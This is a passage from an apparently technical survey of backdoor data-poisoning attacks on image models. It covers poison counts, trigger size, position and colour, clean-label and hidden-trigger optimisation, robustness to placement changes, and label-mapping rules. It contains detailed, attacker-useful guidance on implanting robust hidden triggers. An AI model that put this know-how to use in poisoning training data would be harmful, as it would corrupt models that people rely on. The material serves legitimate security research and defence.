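The maximum similarity score is 1. At the 0.01% poison rate, pairs of stamped pictures had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. A high score means that the stamp has largely replaced the rest of the picture in the model's representation. In a separate check on ordinary pictures, more similar pairs were more likely to get the same label. The score does not measure the attack's success rate for any particular target class.

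They then kept the number of stamped pictures at 300 and increased the dataset from 50,000 to three million pictures. The poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the score hardly changed. With only 75 stamped pictures, the score stayed high in datasets of up to one million pictures and fell at two and three million, where the poison rate was below 0.004%. The number of stamped pictures therefore mattered more than the poison rate until that rate became extremely low.

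Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, did the reverse. They kept the poison rate at 1% and enlarged a CIFAR-10 training set from 500 images to 50,000. Both of the backdoor attacks they tested leave the labels correct. One is the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, which distorts images of the target class and then stamps them. The other is the attack that Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) introduced in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, in which the training images do not contain the stamp at all. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a stamped test image the target label, and each trial used newly drawn images:

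| Poisoned images | All training images | Label-consistent attack (%) | Hidden-trigger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4 | 55 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4 | 56 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30 | 59 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68 | 62 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 92 | 53 |

With 1% of the training set poisoned, the label-consistent attack almost always failed with 200 poisoned images and almost always worked with 500. The hidden-trigger attack improved up to about 100 poisoned images and then levelled off. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone is not a fair way to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes. Their experiment does not show that the number of poisoned images causes these differences, because a network trained on 500 photographs also differs in other ways from one trained on 50,000.

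The two experiments suggest that the number of poisoned images predicts success better than their share of the dataset, as long as that share is above some minimum. The 2017 sunglasses attack, which needed 57 poisoned images among about 600,000, also supports this. But none of this evidence comes from a test that changed only the dataset size while using an opaque, dirty-label square on an ordinary classifier. A large number of poisoned images also does not guarantee success. In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 250 of 2,500 images for a network with frozen features and allowed only very faint changes to each image. The label-consistent attack succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden-trigger attack in 10%.

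Older poison-rate curves are easier to compare as image counts. In 2017, Gu and colleagues reported that as the share of stamped MNIST digits in the training set grew, errors on stamped digits fell and errors on clean digits rose. They stressed that the attack worked even when only 10% of the training set was stamped. That is at least 6,000 digits, about twenty times the number poisoned at the lowest rate in the 2023 study.

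In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) also used a rate of 10%, but measured it as a share of the target class. In a five-class set of flower photographs, this was about 2% of all images, or fewer than 100. A black square 22 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide, worked 75% of the time on ResNet-50, 65% on NasNet and 33% on the smaller NasNet-Mobile.

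Their rate curve for CIFAR-10 covers one network, NasNet, and one target class, trucks, which they chose because it was the hardest to attack. A pattern of faint stripes across the whole picture needed the fewest images. It was already very effective at 2% of the target class, which was only about 60 images after some were set aside for testing and later retraining. So a faint whole-image trigger does not always need more images than a stamp. Unlike the SSBA pattern, the stripes were the same in every picture, and the network was probably freer to adapt to them.

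### How small can a stamp be?

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of their checkerboard on 224 by 224 pixel images, stamping 75 of three million (0.0025%). A 2 by 2 pixel patch had no effect. The attack began to work at 4 by 4, and the score kept rising up to 16 by 16. Larger patches did not do significantly better, and the score may have started to fall at 32 by 32.

The 4-by-4 patch is 1.8% as wide as the image, less than half the share for the smallest square in the 2023 study. On TinyImageNet, whose images Abad and colleagues enlarged to the same 224 pixels, squares of 9 to 18 pixels in the corners mostly failed, even though at least 0.5% of the images were stamped. The two studies differ in many ways, including the pattern and the type of model, but an important difference is probably that training could change all of CLIP's layers. CLIP's size also mattered. A version with one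 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent data on how success varies with trigger size, for a different kind of model called a control policy. The policy is a small convolutional network that learns to drive a simulated car by copying recorded driving. For each frame of 96 by 96 pixels, it chooses one of five actions, such as braking or pressing the gas pedal. The researchers put a red square in the top left corner of some frames in which the recorded driver pressed the gas, and left the recorded actions unchanged. They measured success as the share of stamped frames for which the policy chose gas.

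With 5% of the gas frames stamped, success rose steeply as the trigger grew from very small sizes, then levelled off at about 5 by 5 pixels. Even a 3-by-3 square worked on 96% of frames, although the policy also chose gas on 31% of frames without the square. With 20% of the gas frames stamped, success levelled off in the same size range.

| Model | Stamp and image width (pixels) | Side share | Area share | Result |
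|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fully trained | 2 of 224 | 0.9% | 0.01% | No effect |
| CLIP, fully trained | 4 of 224 | 1.8% | 0.03% | Begins to work |
| CLIP, fully trained | 16 of 224 | 7.1% | 0.5% | No clear gain beyond this size |
| Driving policy, fully trained | 3 of 96 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 96% success |
| Driving policy, fully trained | 5 of 96 | 5.2% | 0.3% | No clear gain beyond this size |
| ResNet on CIFAR-10, mostly frozen | about 8 of 128 | 6% | 0.4% | About 40% success |
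| ResNet on CIFAR-10, mostly frozen | about 10 of 128 | 8% | 0.6% | Over 90% success |

These figures do not give a minimum size for stamps in general. For example, Gu and colleagues needed only a single bright pixel on MNIST digits, where the corner of the image is always dark.

Kalra and colleagues suggest that the poison rate may matter more than the size of the patch, whereas Abad and colleagues concluded the opposite. Kalra and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because success was already close to 100% with 5% of the gas frames stamped and close to its maximum with a patch a few pixels wide. Both curves are flat over most of their length, so lower rates and smaller sizes are more informative. One would also expect the disagreement given the difference in training, since the driving policy could learn its own features for the red square and the frozen networks could not.

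Once a stamp is large enough for the attack to work, an attacker has little reason to enlarge it. A larger stamp is easier for people to see and can hide the object underneath, although it can also escape some detection methods that search a model for an unusually small trigger.

### Why clean-label attacks need more

An attacker who cannot change labels usually needs more poisoned images, a larger patch or both. This is because training with cross-entropy loss adjusts the score of the labelled class in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network currently gives that class. Suppose a stamped stop sign is labelled "speed limit" and the network gives that label a probability of 1%. The adjustment is then proportional to 0.99, and only the stamp distinguishes the picture from an ordinary stop sign. If a stamped bird is correctly labelled "bird" and the network already gives that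 label a probability of 99%, the adjustment is proportional to 0.01, about a hundredth as large. The difference is much smaller early in training, before the network can recognise birds.

Clean-label attacks therefore alter the picture itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the label-consistent attack with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded in 86% of trials with a 3-by-3 patch, 97% with a 5-by-5 patch, and 100% with an 8-by-8 patch. The hidden-trigger attack, with 800 poisoned images, depended more on patch size, and its success rate rose from 20% to 33% to 69% over the same three patches. An 8-by-8 patch covers 6.25% of a 32-by-32-pixel image, about ten times the share covered by the largest square in the 2023 study.

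The patch's pattern mattered as well as its size. When the label-consistent attack used the other attack's pattern, shrunk to the same 3 by 3 pixels, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

The hidden-trigger attack needs a large patch partly because the network never sees the stamp during training. Saha and colleagues start with a picture t from the target class and a picture s̃ from another class with the stamp on it. They then look for a new picture z that solves

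minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of z more than 16 levels (out of 255) away from t

where f is the output of one of the network's later layers. To a person, z looks like t and has the right label, but its features resemble those of the stamped picture. When the victim retrains the final layer, it learns to give those features the target label.

Saha and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a classifier that had to tell only two classes apart. They added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean ones of the target class and used a 30-by-30-pixel patch on images 224 pixels wide. In their best-known example, accuracy on pictures with the patch fell from 98% to 40%, and the other 60% were classified as the target. The attack still failed on 40% of these pictures even though poisoned pictures made up 11% of the target class, a much larger share than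 most attackers could control.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, made a hidden trigger work on networks trained from scratch. They do not match features, because the victim's features do not exist yet when the attacker prepares the images. Instead, they calculate the change in weights that would teach a substitute network to give stamped pictures the target label. They then distort correctly labelled pictures until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. The quantity they minimise is

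1 − cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient, or direction of change, from the distorted pictures, g₂ is the gradient from the stamped ones, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and an 8-by-8 patch, the results were:

| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% |
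| 400 | 0.8% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% |

The paper labels the 400 images as 0.6%, but 400 of 50,000 is 0.8%. Success doubles between 50 and 100 images and then grows more and more slowly. The choice of images also matters. With 500 images picked at random and a substitute network trained once, the attack reached 34% success. It reached 85% when Souri and colleagues chose the images that most influenced training and retrained the substitute several times along the way. A smaller patch of 6 by 6 pixels lowered success to 65%, even though they allowed stronger distortions to compensate.

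On ImageNet they poisoned 500 pictures out of more than a million. Success was 38% with a patch 25 pixels wide, 44% at 30 pixels and 51% at 45 pixels. Stronger distortions raised the 25-pixel result to 52%, about as much as enlarging the patch to 45 pixels did. With the 30-pixel patch, doubling the number of poisoned pictures from 250 to 500 raised success from 27% to 44%, a larger gain than from widening the patch to 45 pixels, which more than doubled its area. This is the reverse of the pattern in the frozen networks, but the standard error on the 44% figure is almost 7 points, so the gain of about 7 points from the larger patch could be chance.

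All these clean-label figures depend heavily on how the victim trains. Most people who train image classifiers use augmentation, randomly flipping and cropping the pictures so that the network sees more variety. A crop can cut off a small stamp in a corner, and a flip moves it to the other side. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation and rescaled the pixel values in the usual way, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 86% to 1% and the hidden-trigger attack's fell from 69% to 11%. Souri and colleagues, who also used augmentation, found that both attacks averaged about 4% with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, while their own attack averaged 80%. In these experiments, the change in training made more difference than any change in patch size or poison rate.

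The driving policy shows that a plain clean-label stamp can sometimes work well. Kalra and colleagues gained almost complete control by stamping a 3-by-3 red square on 2.3% of the data, without changing the recorded actions or otherwise distorting the frames. Gas frames made up about 46% of their data, so they had far more correctly labelled examples to stamp than an attacker has in one class out of ten. A picture of the track may also leave it fairly unclear whether to press the gas or do nothing. If so, the square gives the policy useful information that the rest of the frame does not.

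## How trigger position and colour affect success

No stamp position or colour has worked best on every dataset. For convolutional networks, it matters more that the stamp looks the same and sits in the same place at test time as in training. Moving it three pixels after training can turn an attack that always works into one that usually fails.

### Corners and centres

For *SoK* (2023), Abad and colleagues put square stamps in each of the four corners and in the centre of the image. They trained and tested each model with the stamp in the same place.

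| Dataset | Side of 4% or 6% | Side of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (white stamps) | Corners beat the centre | Little difference |
| CIFAR-10 | Corners beat the centre | Little difference |
| TinyImageNet | Centre works, corners mostly near 0% | Centre works, corners reach 40% at most |

The centre is a poor place only for small stamps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small stamps there mostly scored about 10%, which is what a failed attack scores with ten classes. But the most successful setting on CIFAR-10 also used the centre, with a green square with a side of 8% and 2% of the images poisoned.

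Abad and colleagues attribute the pattern to the object's position in the image. MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects sit in the middle, so a central stamp covers the part the network needs to classify the image, while TinyImageNet objects are often off-centre.

This explains at most half of the pattern. If the objects in TinyImageNet can be anywhere, a stamp should work about equally well anywhere, but the corner stamps mostly failed outright. It is also unclear why covering the object should hurt the attack, since hiding part of a digit removes evidence for the true class and ought to help. Variation in what surrounds the stamp seems a more likely problem. A white square in the middle of an MNIST image lands on a white stroke in some images and on black background in others, whereas the corner is always black.

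The frozen layers, together with image size, might also explain why the ranking reversed. Freezing alone cannot, because all three datasets went through the same pretrained networks. Abad and colleagues enlarged the images to 64 pixels for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 224 for TinyImageNet. ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG shrink an image by a factor of 32 in each direction before their final layers, leaving grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 7 by 7 cells. Every cell in the smallest grid is a corner, but in the largest, overlapping filters can spread a stamp's effect to three neighbours from a corner cell and eight from a central one. ResNet and GoogLeNet then average over all the cells, so a stamp that affects few of the 49 has little influence, and frozen filters cannot adapt to amplify it. This would favour the centre on TinyImageNet. Testing this explanation would require the same photographs at several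 sizes, but the study changed size and dataset together.

Cropping would have a similar effect, but it is only a possible explanation, because the paper describes resizing images straight to 224 pixels and mentions no cropping. Photographs for these networks are commonly enlarged to 256 pixels and cropped to the central 224, which removes 16 pixels at each edge. If the stamps were added before cropping, corner stamps of 4% and 6% (10 and 15 pixels) would disappear, and only a 4-by-4-pixel piece of an 8% stamp (20 pixels) would remain. This would fit the TinyImageNet corner results well.

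Several of the same researchers ran a second study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), and do not mention freezing any layers in it. They trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and put a square of random pixel values at the middle of one of the four edges. When at least 300 of the 50,000 images were stamped and relabelled, the attack worked 100% of the time at every edge. Position made a visible difference only with 25 stamped images. For example, a 4-by-4 stamp at the left edge still did well on Fashion-MNIST.

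This suggests that position matters mainly when the network has trouble learning the stamp for some other reason, such as frozen filters or very few examples. The question remains open because Koffas and colleagues tested neither the centre nor the corners. *BadBone* (2026) compares those positions in attacks on backbones, pretrained networks that users adapt by learning an addition to the input image instead of new weights. In an attack meant only to cause errors, the misclassification rate rose by nearly the same amount with a trigger in the centre (42.02%) as with one in the bottom right corner (41.50%).

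### Colour, contrast and rarity

The clearest colour result comes from MNIST, where black stamps in the corners mostly failed and white ones worked. The corners are already black, so a black stamp leaves the image unchanged. With 2% of the training set poisoned, about 2% of the pictures of each digit carry the target label, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the rest. The best a network can do is give the target a probability of about 2% and output the correct digit.

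On photographs, Abad and colleagues compared black and white with a green, (102, 179, 92), drawn at random so that not all the colours were extreme values. In the centre of TinyImageNet pictures all three colours worked, but green worked best. The 40% success rate in a TinyImageNet corner also came from a green stamp. On CIFAR-10, small black and white stamps in the centre mostly failed while green ones worked. On GoogLeNet, small white stamps worked better than small black ones. With a 4% stamp and a poison rate of 0.5%, success rose from 10% for a black stamp in the top right corner to almost 90% for a white one in the bottom left, so position changed as well as colour. Abad and colleagues report the same tendency when both stamps are in the top right.

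Contrast with the background explains the MNIST result but cannot explain the success of green. A black or white pixel differs from medium grey (128, 128, 128) by about 128 levels in every channel, while the green differs by only 26, 51 and 36.

A second factor is probably how rare the mark is in clean images. Many clean photographs contain black shadows or white highlights and have ordinary labels. If an attacker stamps 500 CIFAR-10 images with a black square, and 500 clean images have a similar dark patch in the same place, a dark patch there predicts the target label only half the time. If only 50 clean images have such a patch, it predicts the target label 91% of the time. A flat square of one particular green may well be rarer than a dark one, but Abad and colleagues tested only one green, so their results are weak evidence about colours in general.

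A theoretical paper, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), supports the idea that rarity helps. It finds that a backdoor is most effective when the trigger changes images in a direction along which the clean data have low variance, meaning that ordinary images hardly differ from one another in that respect. A simple linear classifier shows why this might be so. Let w be its weights for the target class and v a direction in pixel space, of length 1, along which clean images have variance λ. A stamp that moves an image by a distance α along v changes the target score by

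α (w · v)

The same weights also make the target scores of clean images vary, and the part of that variance that comes from v is

λ (w · v)²

If λ is small, training can make w · v large without disturbing clean images much. Contrast is α, and rarity corresponds roughly to a small λ. A white square in an MNIST corner has a large α and a λ of almost zero. A black square in the same corner has an α of zero, so no weight can make it work.

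### Moving or dimming the stamp after training

A physical sticker rarely appears with exactly the position and brightness that the trigger had in the training images. Li, Zhai and colleagues measured how much these can change before a backdoor stops working in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a shorter version of which appeared as *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021). They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images, which is a very high poison rate. The attack worked 100% of the time when the test images had the same square in the same corner.

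The model was not retrained for the next test, which moved the square in the test images. A shift of two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced the success rate to below 50%.

The training procedure probably makes this figure lower than many attackers would get. Li and colleagues padded and randomly cropped the images before adding the square, so the square never moved during training. An attacker who only contributes image files to a dataset cannot arrange this, because the victim crops the images after the attacker has stamped them. The usual CIFAR-10 method adds four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. A 3-by-3 stamp in the very corner would remain whole in 25 of the 81 possible windows (31%) and disappear completely from 32 (40%). Many images with the target label would therefore lack the stamp, but the network would also train on it in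 several positions and might tolerate small shifts better.

To test brightness, Li and colleagues left the square in place and changed its grey pixels from 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Success fell sharply as the grey became darker, but did not fall as it became lighter. The network seems to have learned a minimum contrast rather than an exact shade. Changes to the whole picture mattered much less. A square of black and white pixels still worked 100% of the time on ResNet-34 after random brightness changes of up to 40%, and even after noise that reduced clean accuracy from 94% to 36%. Dimming the whole picture also dims the stamp's surroundings, so the stamp still stands out.

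Later work confirms that a moderately weaker trigger can be enough. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a trigger used at 70% of its training intensity succeeded 91.62% of the time, compared with 99.65% at full intensity. The weaker trigger was also harder for one defence to detect, so an attacker may prefer it. Lin and colleagues write that earlier researchers had commonly assumed that matching the training intensity works best.

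Making the trigger stronger in training than in use does not always help. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* considers an attacker whose trigger has a fixed strength in use, like a sticker of limited size, but can have any strength in the training images. As the training strength increases, success first rises and then declines. One likely reason is that the network can learn to classify images with a very strong trigger while giving the trigger little weight, and that weight is too small for the weaker trigger to change the classification. According to *Lilith* (2026), how far a backdoor extends to triggers that differ more broadly from those in training remains poorly understood.

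An attacker can buy tolerance by varying the placement in training. Li and colleagues randomly mirrored the stamped images, shrank them by up to four pixels and padded them back to full size with black at random positions. They did the same to the clean training images, because otherwise the black borders could have become a trigger themselves. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Test image | VGG-19, fixed placement | VGG-19, varied placement | ResNet-34, fixed placement | ResNet-34, varied placement |
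|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mirrored left to right | 1.1 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels and padded | 22.7 | 100 | 14.9 | 100 |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and padded | 1.6 | 100 | 1.5 | 100 |

Mirroring and shrinking images also serve as a defence against stamps in a fixed place. The backdoor tolerated variation only up to roughly the range used in training. When Li and colleagues shrank the test images by more than four pixels, the attack's success dropped steeply again.

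Varying the trigger's placement also requires enough poisoned images. The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues stamped only a quarter of the target class, and its success rate against VGG-19 on unchanged test images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% when the placement varied. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of poisoned images, from which the network had to learn a more variable mark.

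They also printed some stamped CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. In the photographs they show, the model trained with varied placement always predicted the target class, and the ordinary model never did. There are only a few photographs, but the result fits Gu and colleagues' earlier success with a Post-it note on a real stop sign, since the stickers in their training photographs also varied in position and size.

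### Why sliding filters still depend on position

An attacker should be able to teach a network to respond to a stamp in any position she chooses, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights across the whole image. Koffas and colleagues argue that position should hardly matter for the same reason, since the network should recognise a stamp wherever it appears. However, a network that has learned the stamp in one position will not necessarily respond to it in another.

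When a stamp moves, the response of a filter that detects it moves too. What happens next depends on the later layers. Suppose that one filter ends up with a 4-by-4 grid of responses, a₁ to a₁₆. Some networks average the grid, so the filter contributes to the target score

w × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₆) / 16

and it makes no difference which cell contains the response. Other networks feed the grid into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each cell:

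w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆

If the stamp was always in the bottom right corner during training, only w₁₆, the weight for that cell, needed to increase for the classifier to learn the trigger. When the stamp produces the same response in another cell, that response is multiplied by a weight that training never adjusted for the stamp.

Separate weights cannot be the whole reason, because ResNet-34 averages its grid and still lost the backdoor after a shift of a few pixels. Padding also provides position information. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that they can apply filters at its edges. A filter can therefore respond to a grey square with zeros to its right and below it, a pattern that occurs only in the bottom right corner. When the square moves three pixels inwards, a strip of photograph separates it from the zeros. Each further layer carries information about the border deeper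 into the image.

Downsampling also makes small shifts in a stamp's position matter. Many networks repeatedly halve their grids by keeping only every second position or the strongest response in each 2-by-2 block. If a stamp moves by one pixel, it falls differently on these blocks, and the later layers receive a different pattern. A network that halves its grid five times is guaranteed to respond the same way only if the stamp moves by a multiple of 32 pixels and stays away from the borders.

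When the trigger stays in one place throughout training, nothing penalises a network for depending on its position. The rule "a square in this corner means the target" fits the training data as well as "a square anywhere means the target", because no training image has the square anywhere else. If the placement varies, only the broader rule fits. Abad and colleagues likewise conclude from their position results that convolutional networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute location.

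### What changes in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, patch i becomes the vector

zᵢ = E pᵢ + qᵢ

where pᵢ contains the patch's pixels, E is a matrix that all patches share, and qᵢ is a vector for the patch's position. If a stamp fills one patch exactly and moves to another, E pᵢ stays the same and only qᵢ changes. Self-attention can pass information from any patch to the class token, so in principle the stamp can reach the output from its new place just as easily. A shift of eight pixels is a different matter. It splits the stamp between two patches, neither of which has the pixels that the network saw in training.

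In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a random 3-by-3-pixel pattern, either at the top left or in the centre, and then tested the pattern at all 900 possible positions. It worked only in its original place, and the average success rate was about 10%. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on larger ImageNet photographs. Success rates across the test positions averaged 5.0% for a 3-by-3 pattern and 7.5% for a 9-by-9 pattern, and the backdoor worked only close to the position used in training.

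Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested a transformer with a pattern that filled one of the 196 patches of an ImageNet picture. An opaque pattern placed in the centre during training succeeded 99.3% of the time on average when tested in every patch. A faint pattern, added to the pixels instead of replacing them, averaged 79.8%. They call this the trigger radiating effect, meaning that a transformer that learned the trigger in one patch also responds to it in neighbouring ones.

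The effect of position depends on how strong the pattern is and where it was placed in training. Making a faint central pattern eight times stronger raised its average success from 67% to 99%. The four corner patches responded less than the others. A faint pattern trained at the top left worked well only in its own row and column, perhaps because transformers tend to learn similar position vectors for patches that share a row or column. Alternating between two places in training raised the average by about ten points, but not when both places were corners.

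The comparison is slightly unfair to convolutional networks. Liu, Qiao and colleagues moved the pattern one pixel at a time for those networks but 16 pixels at a time for the transformer, so the pattern always exactly filled one of the transformer's input patches. Their experiment does not show whether a transformer would still respond to a stamp shifted by three pixels, the kind of shift that stopped Li and colleagues' networks from responding.

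Not all stamps show the effect, either. In the same paper, an ordinary BadNets stamp of 16 by 16 pixels worked at least 97.8% of the time in its original patch on each of four datasets, but its average success rate across all patches was between 1.2% and 14.5%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues argue that larger changes to the pixels spread further, but the size of the change cannot be the only factor. BadViT, another attack, optimises its stamp's pattern to attract the transformer's attention. On ten ImageNet classes, the BadNets and BadViT stamps altered the pictures by almost the same total amount, but the BadNets stamp averaged 14% across all patches and the BadViT stamp 100%.

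## Mapping triggers to one, several or all classes

Besides designing the mark, the attacker has to choose which label stamped images from each class should receive. In most of the experiments so far, every stamped image went to the same target. Other rules send each class to its own target, leave most classes unaffected, or use several marks in one model. Some of these rules require the network to do more than detect a stamp, and they usually require more poisoned images.

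### Label rules in a four-class example

A label rule is a function G that takes the true class y of an image and returns the class the attacker wants once the image carries the trigger. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, sort rules by X, the number of different targets. With K classes, X = 1 is the all-to-one rule and X = K is the all-to-all rule, for which the usual formula is

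G(y) = (y + 1) mod K

Each class becomes the next one, and the last becomes the first. For a model with classes 0 to 3, the main rules give these outputs:

| Rule | Trigger | Stamped 0 | Stamped 1 | Stamped 2 | Stamped 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, target 2 | White square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All-to-all | White square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Source-specific, 0 to 2 | White square | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
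| Several triggers, separate targets | White square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Yellow square | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Several triggers, one target | White square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Yellow square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attack success rate has to follow the rule:

ASR = (number with G(y) ≠ y and F(x′) = G(y)) / (number with G(y) ≠ y)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stamped images that the model gives the label the attacker intended. In an all-to-one attack, that label is the same target class for every image. In an all-to-all attack, it is the class after the image's true class, so a model that ignores the stamp scores close to 0%, succeeding only when it mistakes a class for the next one. For a source-specific rule, the ASR covers only stamped images from the source class. An all-to-one backdoor would also get a perfect ASR on those images, so the evaluation must also measure the share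 of stamped images from other classes that the model still classifies correctly.

### What the network has to compute

Suppose a four-class network gives each image a score of 10 for its own class and 0 for the others, and the stamp adds a fixed amount to the score of each class, whatever the picture shows. Adding 12 to the score of class 2 is enough for the all-to-one rule. A stamped image of class 0 then has the scores 10, 0, 12 and 0, so the model outputs class 2. It also outputs class 2 for stamped images of every other class, so the network only needs to detect the trigger.

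Under a source-specific rule, the output must depend on the image's true class as well as the stamp. A stamp that changes each class score by a fixed amount can still achieve this in simple cases. If the stamp subtracts 12 from class 0 and adds 2 to class 2, an image of class 0 ends up with scores of −2, 0, 2 and 0, and the model outputs class 2. An image of class 1 ends up with −12, 10, 2 and 0 and stays in class 1. The network combines the stamp with the true class only when it compares the final scores. With real images the scores are less tidy, and some stamped images of other classes may end up in the target class too.

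For the all-to-all rule, no set of fixed amounts works. Let zᵢ(x) be the score that the clean image x gets for class i, and bᵢ the amount that the stamp adds to it. A stamped image of class i can come out as class i + 1 only if

bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ > zᵢ(x) − zᵢ₊₁(x)

The right-hand side is positive whenever the model classifies the clean image correctly, so b₀ < b₁ < b₂ < b₃. But class 3 has to become class 0, which requires b₀ to be larger than b₃, a contradiction. The same argument rules out fixed amounts for any rule that contains a loop, even one that only swaps two classes.

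The effect of the stamp therefore has to change with the class. A network can arrange this with one hidden unit per class that computes

max(0, cᵢ + s − 1)

where cᵢ is 1 if the image has the features of class i, s is 1 if it has the stamp, and both are otherwise 0. The unit is active only when both are present, and it can then lower the score of class i and raise that of class i + 1.

When several triggers each have a different target class, the network has to distinguish the triggers but can ignore the image's true class. If all the triggers share one target, the network does not need to distinguish them, because a detector for any of them can raise that class's score.

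### All-to-all on digits and photographs

Gu and colleagues had little more difficulty with the all-to-all rule in 2017. Judged by the attacker's labels, their network misclassified 0.56% of stamped MNIST digits. It misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, about the same as the 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. On the usual 10,000 test digits, the difference between 0.56% and 0.48% is about eight images.

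Nines had the highest error rate both with and without the stamp, at 0.99%. This makes sense because a network that mistakes a 9 for a 4 will probably label the stamped version a 5 instead of a 0. Clean accuracy is therefore a rough ceiling on all-to-all success. An all-to-one attack has no such ceiling because it works just as well on images the network would misclassify without the stamp.

MNIST is an easy test because nearly any network recognises the digits. Wang, Tian and colleagues also tried the rules on CIFAR-10, using a white 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger and a ResNet-18 as the classifier. The network's clean accuracy was 91.7%. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. No rule with more than one target reached a 72% success rate.

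A rate of 0.2% is only 100 stamped images. With one target, all 100 are examples of the same association, whereas with ten targets there are about ten examples of each. At 0.5%, or 250 images, all-to-all success rose to 75.9%, so the network could learn most of the rule but needed more examples than for all-to-one. The training losses are consistent with this. With one target, the loss on stamped images fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data, but with ten it fell more slowly and was even higher than the loss on clean images.

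The choice of targets also matters. Most researchers send each class to the next one or draw the targets at random, but Wang, Tian and colleagues look for a mapping that is easier to learn. They first train a substitute network on clean data and compute the average feature vector Pᵢ for each class. They then sort the classes into X groups with similar averages, and give each group C the target G(C) so as to maximise

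Σ over groups C, Σ over classes j in C of ‖Pⱼ − P_G(C)‖

Similar classes share a target that looks as different from them as possible. On CIFAR-10 with two targets, the method maps cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and everything else to "dog". Fixed score changes could not produce this mapping, because it sends dogs to "truck" and trucks to "dog".

| Dataset | Number of targets | Average gain in success (percentage points) |
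|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 5.2 / 9.2 / 5.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 50 / 100 | 25.8 / 17.5 / 5.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 100 / 200 | 22.0 / 14.0 / 6.4 |

These are gains over the usual mappings, averaged over several poison rates. They are smallest or nearly smallest when every class has its own target, because there is nothing to group. The TinyImageNet averages exclude the lowest rate, 0.5%, at which neither method implanted the backdoor. That rate gives 500 stamped images for 200 classes, or 2.5 per class.

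The evidence is better for grouping similar classes than for choosing distant targets. Across 200 random two-target mappings, attack success correlated at 0.51 with how well the groups matched class similarity. In a separate all-to-all test, its correlation with distance to the target was 0.42, which was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, leaving out the grouping step lowered attack success by 23.8 points, while leaving out the distance step lowered it by 0.8.

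Opaque stamps suit these rules better than patterns blended into the whole picture. With five target classes, three kinds of patch succeeded about 90% of the time, and two kinds of blended pattern succeeded less than 80% of the time. (The paper gives the poison rate for this test as 0.1%, but its other results suggest it was 1%.) Wang, Tian and colleagues explain that a whole-image pattern interferes with the features the network needs to recognise the true class, while a small patch leaves most of them intact. This interference would matter much less in an all-to-one attack.

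### A stamp that works on only one class

The BadNets attack on stop signs is meant to be source-specific. But if every stamped image in the training set has the label "speed limit", the stamp alone predicts that label perfectly, so the network can fit the data by learning the simpler all-to-one rule. Gu and colleagues reported error rates for 90 pairs of digits, but only for stamped images of the source digit. These rates do not show whether the network still classified a stamped 7 as a 7 when the source digit was 1.

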